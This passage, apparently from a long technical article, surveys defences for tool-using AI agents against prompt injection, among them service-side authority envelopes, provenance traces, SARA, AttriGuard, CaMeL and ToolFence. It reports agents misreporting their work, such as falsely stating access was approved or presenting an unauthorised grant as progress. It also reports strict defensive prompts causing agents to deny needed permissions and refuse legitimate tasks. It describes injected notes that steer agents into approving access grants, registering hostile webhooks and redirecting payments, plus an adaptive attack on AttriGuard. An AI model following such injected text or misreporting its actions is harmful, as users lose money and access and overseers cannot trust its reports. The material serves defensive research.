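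In their words, the agent "becomes" the user, and the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Claude for Chrome blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, including banks. This is effective, but it would also prevent Dana's errand.

### Hossen's experiment

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured how often an agent presses a button that its user never mentioned, testing two actions that change who has access to an account. He built agents on browser-use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and ran them in June 2026 against his own test server. The server treated every request from the agent's browser as coming from a logged-in user.

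In the consent scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. This task doesn't involve approving anything. Someone else has added a two-sentence note to the page that describes an unfinished access review as an obstacle to the work. The review page is on a different origin. It shows a request from a program called Billing Export Helper for access to an account called Billing Workspace, with a button to approve it.

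The other scenario concerns a webhook, an address to which a service sends data when something happens. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide, and the guide contains an address on an outside server. If the agent registers that address, the account's future billing events will go there. This is closer to Dana's errand, because the user asked for this kind of work and pointed to a document for the details, but the user never chose where the billing data should go.

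Hossen compared the attacks with three other conditions. In the authorised control, the task itself named the program and account, or the webhook address, so completing the action was correct. In the benign control, the task was the same as in the attack, but the page contained a harmless note. He ran the near-miss control only for the consent scenario. Its task authorised the right program for a different account, Billing Workspace Archive, while the page contained a request for Billing Workspace. This control tests whether the agent or a defence detects a mismatch in a single detail, like the one between 4471 and 9026.

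Without a defence, the unauthorised action completed in all 73 attack runs (53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations). No agent sent a request in the 92 benign runs, so the note caused the requests. The note did not tell the agent to disregard its task. In one summary that Hossen reproduces, GPT-5.5 reported the approval to the user as progress. Agents approved the consent request even though the page displayed a permission whose identifier contained the word "privileged", and even when one version of the page asked the reader to review the details first.

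The result of 73 out of 73 is not a general rate, because each scenario used one direct note in the visible text of the page. On another version of the consent pages, an older model, GPT-5.4, approved in 4 of 10 runs. With a vaguer note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved in 4 of 10 and GPT-5.4 in none. The main result shows that once the agent decides to take the action, nothing else in the chain stops it. The service received a well-formed request from a valid session and had no reason to refuse.

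#### Telling the model the rule

The simplest defence is to state the policy to the model. Hossen added instructions to the agent's prompt saying that only the user's task could authorise an account, a program or a permission, that page text was untrusted, and that the agent must not approve anything the task did not explicitly require. Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed the grant in 7 of 10 consent attacks. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had asked for.

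The same instruction appeared to work much better on a different version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version used the words "OAuth consent", had addresses that identified each party's role, and marked the injected note as untrusted in the page's code. Ten runs leave wide margins of error on the attack success rate (roughly 35 to 93% for the plain pages and 0 to 45% for the labelled ones), and the versions differ in too many ways to show which cue mattered. Still, a developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have concluded that the instruction nearly solved the problem, even though real attackers have no reason to label their text.

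### Moving the check to the service

Hossen's own defence leaves the agent and its prompt alone. The authority envelope is the set of exact actions that the user's task authorises, fixed before the agent starts. For a consent grant, an action consists of the program, the account and the scope, meaning the extent of the access. For a webhook, it is the address. When a request arrives, the service works out which action it would carry out and looks for that action in the envelope. If *E* is the envelope and *a*(*r*) is the action that request *r* would perform, the rule is

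allow *r* only if *a*(*r*) ∈ *E*

The row-level check had only the principal, the row and the operation to go on. The gate adds *E*, which is derived from the user's task and which no web page can change, because it exists before the agent has read one. With the gate in place, the results were:

| Condition | What the task authorised | Runs in which the agent sent a request | Runs in which the action completed |
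|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Nothing | 70 of 70 | 0 |
| Authorised control | The action on the page | 73 of 73 | 73 |
| Near-miss, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same program, other account | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Near-miss, GPT-5.5 | Same program, other account | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Benign control | Nothing | 0 of 73 | 0 |

The agents were as easy to steer as before. They sent the request in every attack run and often tried again after a refusal, making 103 requests in 70 runs, all of which the service rejected. In the near-miss condition, GPT-5.5 detected that the accounts differed and declined to approve, but Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account every time. A gate that compared only the program's name would have accepted those five approvals.

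The zero in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack tasks had an empty envelope and the test server offered no route around the gate. An attack could have succeeded only if the gate's code was faulty. The authorised controls are useful mainly because a gate that refused everything would have scored equally well on the attacks. Together, the attack tasks and the controls show that the comparison works if the envelope is right.

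The gate also did not stop the note from reaching the user. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent's final summary listed approving the access review as a next step. In two more, it falsely stated that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice to approve would personally press the genuine button on the genuine page, and every origin check would then correctly report a human gesture. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

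### Who writes the envelope?

Hossen tested two ways of producing an envelope. In one, an application declares the authorised action in structured form next to the task. In the other, a short program extracts the action from the wording of the task. This program recognises only the two sentence forms used in the authorised controls and returns an empty envelope for everything else, so the experiment doesn't show how well extraction works on ordinary writing. A program that handled free text would make mistakes, each of which would either block an action the user wanted or allow one they didn't.

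The bill brings out a more awkward consequence. Under Hossen's policy, an action belongs in the envelope only if the task names its details:

```
"Pay 100 dollars to the payee named in the bill."   E = { }
"Pay 100 dollars to account 4471."                  E = { (account 4471, 100 dollars) }
```

With the first wording, the gate refuses the payment to 9026, but also the one to 4471. Hossen accepts this drawback. His webhook task pointed to the guide for the address, so the gate would have rejected any address in the guide, legitimate or hostile. The gate allows the action if the user restates the task with the address in it. Restating the task seems tolerable for a webhook set up once, but it removes much of the benefit for someone who delegates bills to avoid copying out account numbers. Hossen did not measure how often users would have to restate a task.

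The amount of detail in the envelope also matters. In the experiment, the server checked the program and account against the envelope but took the scope from its own record of the pending request. Hossen notes that a real envelope would have to name the scope, because the outside program chooses the scope it asks for. Payments raise a further question about repetition, because the gate as described tests whether an action is in a set, and an identical second payment of 100 dollars to account 4471 is in the set too.

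The envelope also has to reach the service. Hossen's server received it directly at the start of each run. A real service would need a channel from the user's side that page content cannot write to, and would need to know that an agent is driving the session. Ordinary browser checks don't reveal that, as the bank's view of the agent showed. If Dana and her agent share one session, the bank must either find another way to tell them apart or apply the envelope to both, and so refuse payments she makes by hand. Giving the agent a separate credential would be one way to distinguish them, and later versions of OAuth tokens can carry narrower authority of this kind.

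The problem is easier for a company whose agents use its own applications, because it controls both. For webhooks, the company could place the check in a proxy or in the agent's browser, since the request contains the full address. A consent approval is harder to check from outside, because the request may contain little more than a press of "approve", and only the service can identify the program and account involved. Wherever the check is placed, it protects only the operations it covers, so an attacker who knows about it can try to steer the agent to an unchecked operation with a similar effect.

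### Permission pop-ups without an attacker

On phones, the consent screen is a pop-up that asks whether an app may, for example, use the microphone or read the contacts. An agent that operates a phone will encounter these pop-ups during ordinary tasks. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) examined how agents respond to them when nobody is attacking. The study ran 1,072 trials, using four models (Doubao, Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen) on 67 tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, the researchers inserted a pop-up that asked for one of four permissions, ranging from necessary to plainly excessive.

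For an alarm clock, the necessary permission was to send notifications, because the alarm could not alert anyone without it. The excessive permission was microphone access, which would let the user stop the alarm by voice. Three outside experts judged the pop-ups without seeing the models' answers, and agreed 95.8% of the time on whether an agent should allow a request. Even so, GPT-5 granted excessive permissions in 25.6% of trials, Doubao in 26.8%, Qwen in 56.1% and Gemini in 69.2%.

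The models' decisions depended heavily on whether the requesting app seemed to belong to the task, not just on the permission requested. During a calendar task, they granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it appeared to come from the calendar app, but never when the same request carried the name of a music app. They also accepted a nonsensical request from an app that matched the task. In one pop-up, the calendar app requested the user's contacts in order to share playlists. Qwen refused this request in all ten trials during a music task but granted it in 13 of 14 during a calendar task.

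Prompts reduced unneeded grants, but could also make models deny necessary permissions. When the researchers told the models to identify the task, identify the permission and deny anything not strictly necessary, the rate of unneeded grants fell to 1.5% or less for every model. But the share of necessary permissions granted also fell, from 100% to 31.8% for Gemini and from 67.6% to 16.2% for GPT-5. A gentler prompt, which only asked the model to consider whether the task required the permission, cut Gemini's unneeded grants to 22.7%, and Gemini still granted 94% of the necessary permissions. In a smaller test on the calendar app, two combinations of model and prompt got all sixteen decisions right, so the trade-off is not inevitable, though it seems hard to predict which combinations will avoid it.

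The pop-ups were artificial and the study covered a single agent framework, so the exact rates may not carry over to a phone in daily use. A more lasting difficulty is that people don't name every permission a task needs. A person who says "set an alarm for seven" doesn't mention notifications, but the alarm needs them. An envelope limited to what the task names would refuse notifications as well as the microphone. To allow notifications but not the microphone, somebody has to work out what the request implies. *"Allow" to Achieve* suggests giving that decision to a separate component that approves only well-understood cases and refers the rest to the user. The researchers have not yet built or tested one.

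## How can a user's request be followed through an agent's run?

To decide whether a request covers a particular call, a checker needs to know how the agent got from the request to the call. By the time an agent asks to make a payment, it may have read a dozen files and messages, and nothing in the call shows which of them supplied the account number. The bank has no record of this, but the program that runs the agent handled all of that text and can keep one.

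### What a trace has to contain

The trace of Dana's errand must include her request, every text the agent read and its source, every tool call with all its arguments, and every result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the scope of the agent's permissions and the policy that applied, but warns that the record should stay small enough to protect people's privacy.

A gap in the record can make the rest useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows that something happened but not what. Similarly, a log entry that reads "paid bill, 100 dollars" fits both of Dana's candidate payments. According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor who checks a log against a rule, such as one requiring prior approval for a certain tool, may find that the agent complied, that it broke the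 rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. They add that if the log has no field for something the rule depends on, the auditor can never tell, however many events the log contains.

The trace should also include failed attempts. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log shows only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way past the check.

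Some values are used again after the run in which they first appeared. If Dana's agent saves a note that the company's account is 9026 but doesn't record that a stranger supplied the number, next month the agent will find it among its own notes. Values also pass between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a database write that starts as a person's request and passes through several agents before a tool carries it out. Each agent has a valid identity, but nobody preserves the chain back to the request. The paper calls this the attribution gap. Signed delegation records are one way to close it.

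The agent's own log may also leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that lists three emails when the gateway that delivered them recorded four. If the missing email was the only one sent without permission, the log looks the same as it would after a run with no violation. An auditor therefore needs a second record that the party being audited cannot alter. Keeping one need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each call before it runs and keeps tamper-evident records.

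### Why the order of events doesn't show the cause

A complete log would show that the agent read the bill, searched the mailbox and then made a payment, but it wouldn't show why the agent chose that payee. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, a log shows that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

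Their survey distinguishes links between events by how they are established. The program that runs the agent can directly record that a call produced a result, or that a step had a certain text available. Whether the text affected the step has to be inferred, for instance by removing the text and running the step again. The agent can also report where it got a value, but this is the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. If Dana's agent reports that it took the account number from the bill, that report still needs to be checked.

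This makes some official advice harder to follow than it looks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log "the influence of retrieved information on decisions", but a program can't record influence as it happens, because influence isn't an event. More detailed logs don't solve this. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who need to establish causes keep ordinary step-by-step logs and put the remaining effort into making steps replayable.

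Most current systems record less than Dana's case needs. Only five of the 27 entries in the survey's comparison of systems track individual arguments. The others track only whole steps, whole calls or the claims in an answer. None of the descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed mentions protection against later changes to the trace.

### Labelling the bill

A system that tracks arguments can attach a source label to each value. Here is the run that ends with the bad payment:

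| Step | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana's request | Amount: 100 dollars | User |
| | Payee: whoever the bill names | User |
| 2. Read the bill | Argument: the file's name | User |
| | Result: account 4471 | Bill |
| 3. Search the mailbox | Argument: a search term | Model |
| | Result: account 9026 | Message |
| 4. Pay | Argument: 100 dollars | User |
| | Argument: account 9026 | Message |

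The payee in step 4 is an authority-bearing argument, meaning one that determines whom or what a call reaches. Its label shows that the number came from a message, which is a problem because Dana's request referred to the bill.

Agents also combine values and rewrite them, so the labels need a rule for derived values. The usual one is that a derived value keeps the sources of all its inputs. If *L*(*v*) is the set of labels on a value *v*, and *v* was made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

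*L*(*v*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ)

If ordinary code adds up the totals of two bills, for example, the sum carries both bills' labels. The rule works well there because the code has only two inputs. A language model's input is the entire text so far. By step 4 that text includes the request, the bill and the message, so a strict reading of the rule gives the two candidate payments these labels:

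```
pay(100, 4471)   amount: {user, bill, message}   payee: {user, bill, message}
pay(100, 9026)   amount: {user, bill, message}   payee: {user, bill, message}
```

Now the labels can't distinguish the two payments. A check that refused any payee with a message label would refuse both, and Dana's agent couldn't pay anyone after opening the message. Wang and colleagues make the underlying point that a record of the texts a step used includes more texts than the step depended on.

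The table above avoids this by matching values. It labels 9026 "Message" because the number appears in the message and nowhere else. Matching works for account numbers that the agent copies exactly, but it can miss a paraphrase. If the message describes a company without naming it, and the model works out the name and looks up its account, matching finds no link between the name and the message.

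Text can also influence a choice without supplying any part of the answer. Suppose the bill lists two accounts, and the message leads the agent to choose the second. The account number came from the bill, so its label is correct, but the sender of the message decided where the money went. Tracking through summaries, paraphrases and stored memories is one of the open problems that Wang and colleagues list for the field.

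### Who proposed the action?

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes the lineage of data from the origin of an action. An email address in a list of contacts is ordinary data. If a document contains an instruction to forward a report to that address, the document is the source of a proposed action, with the address as its recipient. The address could have the same lineage in both cases, so a lineage label would not distinguish them.

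The paper's system, SARA, looks for such proposals. Before the agent starts, SARA turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, which serves as the authorisation root. Each entry gives an operation, the objects or recipients it may reach, and any arguments the user supplied. Dana's entry would be a payment of 100 dollars to the payee named in the bill. Hossen's authority envelope lists exact actions, so it was empty for this request. SARA's list instead sets an outer limit, and information from the run can fill in the details.

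Each time a tool returns a result, SARA passes it to a separate model, the probe, along with the list of available tools but without the user's request. The probe checks whether the text could prompt a particular action by itself. It doesn't assess whether the text is malicious, since an honest supplier's request for payment also proposes an action. If the probe finds a proposal, SARA records it for the rest of the task, without permitting or forbidding the action, and starts reviewing later calls that have outside effects.

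To pass the review, a call must fall within the authorisation root. Anything it relies on must have come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Each argument also needs support from the user's request, those earlier calls or a harmless default. An argument that first appeared in an outside proposal cannot gain support just by appearing again. If the message contains a request to pay account 9026 and the agent then looks up that account at the bank, the lookup shows that the account exists but doesn't authorise the payment.

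SARA's treatment of Dana's bill would depend on the bill's wording. If the bill requests payment, as most bills do, the probe records a proposal to pay 4471 and the review begins. When the agent later finds 9026 in the mailbox, SARA accepts the number as data that cannot establish a new recipient, so it should refuse the payment to 9026. It might also refuse the payment to 4471. Because that proposal came from the bill, the payment passes only if SARA accepts that Dana's phrase "the payee named in the bill" determines which account to pay.

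Suppose the bill and the message only state their account numbers. Neither text proposes an action, so the review never starts, and SARA's rules allow either payment. A stranger can therefore obtain a payment with a plausible statement of fact, but not with an explicit instruction.

### Replaying a step with less outside influence

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which tests by experiment whether outside content caused a call. The system runs each step a second time, after rewriting the outside content to make it less able to steer the agent. If the agent proposes the same call again, the system attributes the call to the user's request. If the agent doesn't propose it again, the outside content probably caused it.

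He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure. Let *c* be a proposed call, *H* the agent's text so far, and *H*′ the same text after outside content has lost its power to steer but kept its information. The control effect of the outside content is

log P(*c* | *H*) − log P(*c* | *H*′)

If the agent would make a payment with probability 0.9 given *H* and 0.09 given *H*′, the effect is ln(0.9/0.09), or about 2.3. If both probabilities are 0.9, the effect is zero. Commercial models usually don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the step once with the rewritten text and checks whether the agent still makes the call.

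The second run keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged so that small differences in planning don't build up. Another language model rewrites the text, turning anything that looks like a tool call into ordinary sentences and instructions into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

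AttriGuard then compares the two runs. A call fails if the second run contains no call to the same operation, and passes if it contains an identical one. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. AttriGuard executes the calls that pass and returns a warning to the agent for the rest. The call it executes always comes from the run with the original text, because rewriting can damage details the task needs. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini act directly on rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

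For Dana's bill, the result again depends on the message. If the message instructs the agent to use 9026, rewriting may weaken the instruction enough for the second run to choose 4471. AttriGuard then gives its judge Dana's request and both versions of the payment, but not the earlier tool results, so the judge can't check which account the bill names. If the message only states a number, rewriting has little to remove, and both runs may choose 9026.

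*AgentSentry* (2026) uses a similar replay each time a tool result comes back, but counts two calls as different if any argument differs after it standardises the format. This would catch a change from 4471 to 9026 without a judge. But strict matching can also reject harmless variation. When He and colleagues removed the judge from AttriGuard, the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 70.6% to 64.7%.

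### Costs and errors

The evaluation of SARA also tested AttriGuard on the same two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks depend more on information that the agent finds along the way. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Benchmark and model | No defence | SARA | AttriGuard |
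|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 72.5% | 0.06% / 66.7% | 0.48% / 59.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% / 65.0% | 0.17% / 56.0% | 1.02% / 47.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% / 87.7% | 0.62% / 81.2% | 0.68% / 80.4% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9% / 79.0% | 0.63% / 67.1% | 1.17% / 64.3% |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also stopped some legitimate work, especially on AgentDyn. With Llama 3.3 70B, SARA reduced the share of tasks completed on that benchmark from 51.5% to 38.3%. The agent has to find another route after each refusal, and weaker models are worse at this.

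*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also reports tests of SARA with parts removed, using GPT-4o-mini. Without the probe and its record of proposed actions, attack success rose to 3.4% on AgentDojo and 3.0% on AgentDyn. Without the final check on individual arguments, it rose to 2.5% and 2.7%, though the agent completed more tasks. Removing the history of allowed calls did not increase attack success, but the agent's task completion rate during attacks fell by about 10 and 13 percentage points. Agents often need a file name or order number that the user couldn't have supplied, and without the history SARA had little basis for accepting one.

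These defences also make the agent slower and more expensive to run. With SARA, the models processed 1.9 times as much text as they did undefended on AgentDojo, and 2.2 times as much on AgentDyn. In He and colleagues' own measurements, AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. It also roughly doubled the text that Llama processed. AttriGuard produced more false alarms on long tasks, where each legitimate call has to pass its own replay. On travel tasks, which needed up to 18 calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%.

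The attacks in the table used four fixed styles of wording, but a real attacker can adapt to a defence. He and colleagues therefore gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 test cases. It succeeded in four cases (6.6%) with Gemini 2.5 and six (9.8%) with Llama 3.3. Against the other defences they tested, its success rate was between 25% and 82%.

All of the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a particular website. Many tasks might reasonably involve looking up more information, so the attacker could drop the forceful language and merely mention the site. The visit still appeared in the replay because it looked like part of the user's task. Paying 9026 also looks like part of Dana's task, which makes her case harder than an attack that asks for something unrelated.

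He and colleagues excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases in AgentDojo. These were attacks that involve no tool call and cases in which the user had fully handed the decision to outside content, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Dana's request hands one such decision, the choice of payee, to the bill. If somebody had altered the bill, AttriGuard could correctly attribute the payment to Dana's request and the money would still go to the wrong account.

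### Do models keep track of authority themselves?

External checks would matter less if models gave each source only the authority it should have. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models do this on 450 tasks, each with one correct next tool call. They added a single statement to the text and compared two versions that differed only in whether the statement was marked as coming from a trusted, current source or an untrusted, external one.

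The statement agrees with the correct action in supporting cases and gives a specific alternative in competing cases. If a customer wants to exchange items, a supporting statement would be that the customer requested an exchange, and a competing one would be an instruction to cancel the order instead. For Dana's payment, a competing statement would be that the account is 9026.

Across five open-weight models, changing the marker altered the model's choice of tool or argument in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. Some change is desirable, so these are not failure rates. A model that always ignored the markers would score zero on both. In competing cases, changing the marker from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0% of all choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

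The error rates show more directly how much authority the models gave to untrusted text. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases with no added statement and in 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement, even though their instructions set out which sources had authority. They only partly discounted the untrusted statement. Without those instructions, the error rate was 14.9%. The benefit of the instructions varied widely between models. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's did not fall.

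A model can also depend on the wrong source even when its answer is correct, and a test that checks only the answer would miss this. In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, while an old stored preference is for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it returned to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons of this kind.

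Liao and colleagues built these tasks to stress models, so the percentages don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. The source markers were lines of text, whereas a working agent receives its material through separate tools and memory stores. The experiment also depended on people deciding which source may settle which choice. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample using a written guide, their consensus matched the researchers' labels only 78.9% of the time.

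## How does a trace become a decision to allow or refuse a call?

Source labels can show that account 9026 came from a message, but only Dana's request can show where the payee was supposed to come from. Most recent systems therefore turn the request into rules before the agent reads anything else, then check the run against those rules.

### Why the policy comes first

Before the run, a planner (usually a language model) converts the user's request into a policy, which lists the tools the agent may call and restricts their arguments. During the run, a mediator (trusted code between the agent and its tools) compares each proposed call with the policy, then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a reviewer. SARA's list of permitted effects is one such policy.

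Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, give their planner only the user's request and the list of tools. A stranger's message therefore cannot influence the policy the planner writes, even if the planner would have followed instructions in that message. The planner can still misinterpret Dana's request. Hostile text could also reach it through the tool descriptions if an outsider wrote them, but Wang, Li and Tian assume that attackers cannot change those descriptions.

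The mediator also has to verify the information it relies on. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the program that runs the agent treats every proposed call as untrusted data and looks up the facts the policy needs in the underlying records. If the policy requires a customer's approval, the agent can't satisfy it just by claiming that the customer approved. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also guards against changes made after a call is approved. The system computes a fingerprint of the approved call, and the mediator computes it again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ.

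According to *Faramesh* (2026), a mediator can be part of the agent program, run beside it on the same machine, act as a proxy, or be a hosted service. The choice affects speed and what happens when something fails, but it should not change the decisions. Hossen's gate was at the service, where it had access to the request but not to the run that led to it.

### The request as a program

Much of this work starts from CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside material and returns values in a fixed format, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Dana's errand might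 become:

```
bill  = read_file("bill.txt")
payee = extract(bill, "account number of the payee")
pay(amount = 100, payee = payee)
```

Here `extract` passes the bill to the quarantined model. If the bill contained an instruction to do something else, that model could at most return an unexpected value for `payee`, because it can't add a line to the program.

Outside text can still corrupt values, so the interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. In an ordinary agent, strict labelling gave both of Dana's candidate payments the same labels, but it works here because the program states which inputs each value depends on. The value of `payee` depends on the bill and not on the mailbox, even if another line of the program searches the mailbox. This program therefore can't pay account 9026 unless that number comes from the bill.

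Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, which examines the arguments and their tags and returns a decision with a reason. This policy can easily be too strict. One sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning it derives from an untrusted source. That rule would also block the payment to 4471, because the quarantined model took that number from a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of CaMeL in which a recipient's address taken from an email also stays marked as untrusted. To allow the payment, Dana's policy would have to accept the bill specifically as a source for the payee.

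Restricting answers to a fixed format gives only limited protection. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Even an answer containing so little information can determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so the workflow must still establish that the source has the authority to approve a release.

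CaMeL checks policies one call at a time, as the program runs, so a long task may not fail until its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. Their system converts the program into a set of states and uses a model checker, which explores every possible path, to test rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If some path breaks a rule, the system sends that path to the planning model and prompts it to repair the program. The system approximates loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

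*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the checks into the compiler for the Scala programming language, so agents can write recursive functions, which CaMeL's Python subset excludes. The paper also points out that values lose their tags once they enter a model's conversation, for example in a summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter to several agents and keeps the tags attached when one agent passes a value to another.

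### What a fixed plan costs

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack applications. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. After a run, code checks the state of the simulated applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task or achieved the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple.

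When Wang, Li and Tian tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, no attacks succeeded, whereas 17% succeeded against the undefended agent. But CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 73% to 48%. In their timing tests, a task took 49 seconds with CaMeL and 5.3 seconds without a defence. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as still high, so the size of the drop in completed tasks may depend on the model and the set-up.

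AgentDojo also suits defences that rely on fixed plans. Li, Wen and colleagues count only six of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan along the way. In one of the other tasks, which is similar to Dana's, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, and a planner can predict both steps from the request. A defence can do well on such tasks by holding the agent to its initial plan.

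Li, Wen and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all of them require replanning. In Wang, Li and Tian's tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, which is the same result an agent that did nothing would get.

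### Capability tokens

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call as it goes, and focuses on the mediator. Its opening example is the same as Dana's errand.

Before the agent starts, an isolated language model, the compiler, reads the user's request and the tool definitions. It produces a list of capabilities, each permitting one kind of call. Where Hardy's capability identified a single object, ToolFence's specifies a tool, the kind of effect (such as reading or moving money), the number of permitted uses, and a binding for each argument. There are three kinds of binding:

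- An attested argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record that the system fixed before the run.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular earlier tool call.
- A free argument can be anything, because it doesn't determine whom or what the call reaches.

The compiler is a language model, so ToolFence limits what it can decide. The compiler must cite words in the request as evidence for each capability with side effects, and ordinary code checks the citation. That code also replaces the compiler's description of each tool's effect with one from a list the system controls. The agent may see tool descriptions written by outsiders, but the compiler and the mediator use only the controlled list. A hostile tool description can therefore mislead the agent without creating a capability.

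At runtime, ToolFence represents the state of the task as a Petri net, a model of a process in which tokens sit in places and a step can occur only when the tokens it needs are present. One place records how far the task has progressed, another holds capability tokens, and another collects tool results as evidence. The net is "guarded" because each step also has a condition, and "coloured" because tokens carry data, such as an account number. For a proposed call *c* and a capability token *γ*, the condition is:

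allow *c* only if stage(*γ*) ∧ tool(*c*, *γ*) ∧ arguments(*c*, *γ*) ∧ uses left(*γ*) > 0

A call is allowed only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match, every argument satisfies its binding, and at least one permitted use remains.

Tool results can help a call meet the condition on arguments, because ToolFence searches the evidence for the value of a derived binding. But only the initial set-up or an approved grant can create a capability token. If the stranger's message contained a perfect imitation of a payment authorisation, ToolFence would store it as evidence, and the agent would gain no new permission.

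#### The two payments

In ToolFence's worked example of a payment capability, both the recipient and the amount are attested, because the user stated them. Dana didn't state an account number, so her payee needs a derived binding:

```
tool:    pay            uses: 1
amount:  attested       100, from the request
payee:   derived        from the call that read bill.txt
```

The mediator would then treat the candidate calls as follows:

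| Condition | Payment to 4471 | Payment to 9026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has read the bill | Yes | Yes |
| Tool and effect match | Yes | Yes |
| Amount equals 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Payee appears in the bill | Yes | No |
| A use remains | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The mediator can make this decision without a language model. The decision is also the same whether the message contained an instruction or only stated an account number, whereas SARA and AttriGuard might both have missed a plain statement. But the binding has to point to the call that read this particular file. If it pointed to the file reader in general, an account number from any file the agent opened would pass.

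The limit on uses prevents the repeated payment that Hossen's envelope would have allowed. The mediator reserves the single use before it sends the payment, and the use is consumed when a receipt arrives from the bank. If the bank confirms that it made no payment, the use becomes available again. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, so the agent can't pay again just because a confirmation didn't arrive. Under the simpler rule in *Agenra* (2026), every attempt that the mediator admits counts against the limit, whatever the outcome.

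### Steps that the policy left out

A policy written before the run will often omit something. Li, Cao and Xiao give the example of a user who wants a particular online document attached to an email reply. The agent may need to search for the document and look at several candidates, and the compiled policy may not cover those steps. Zhou and Zhang recommend handling such omissions in stages. The user first authorises limited exploration, the agent looks for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and it asks for more only if it finds none.

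When ToolFence refuses a call because no capability covers it, it can send a proposal for the missing capability to a separate language model, the reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's request and a description of the capability, including where each argument must come from. It should approve only what the request needs, and refuse any sensitive argument that the agent made up. After an approval, the agent must propose the call again, and the mediator checks the actual argument values. ToolFence can reuse an approved pattern in later sessions, but not its values.

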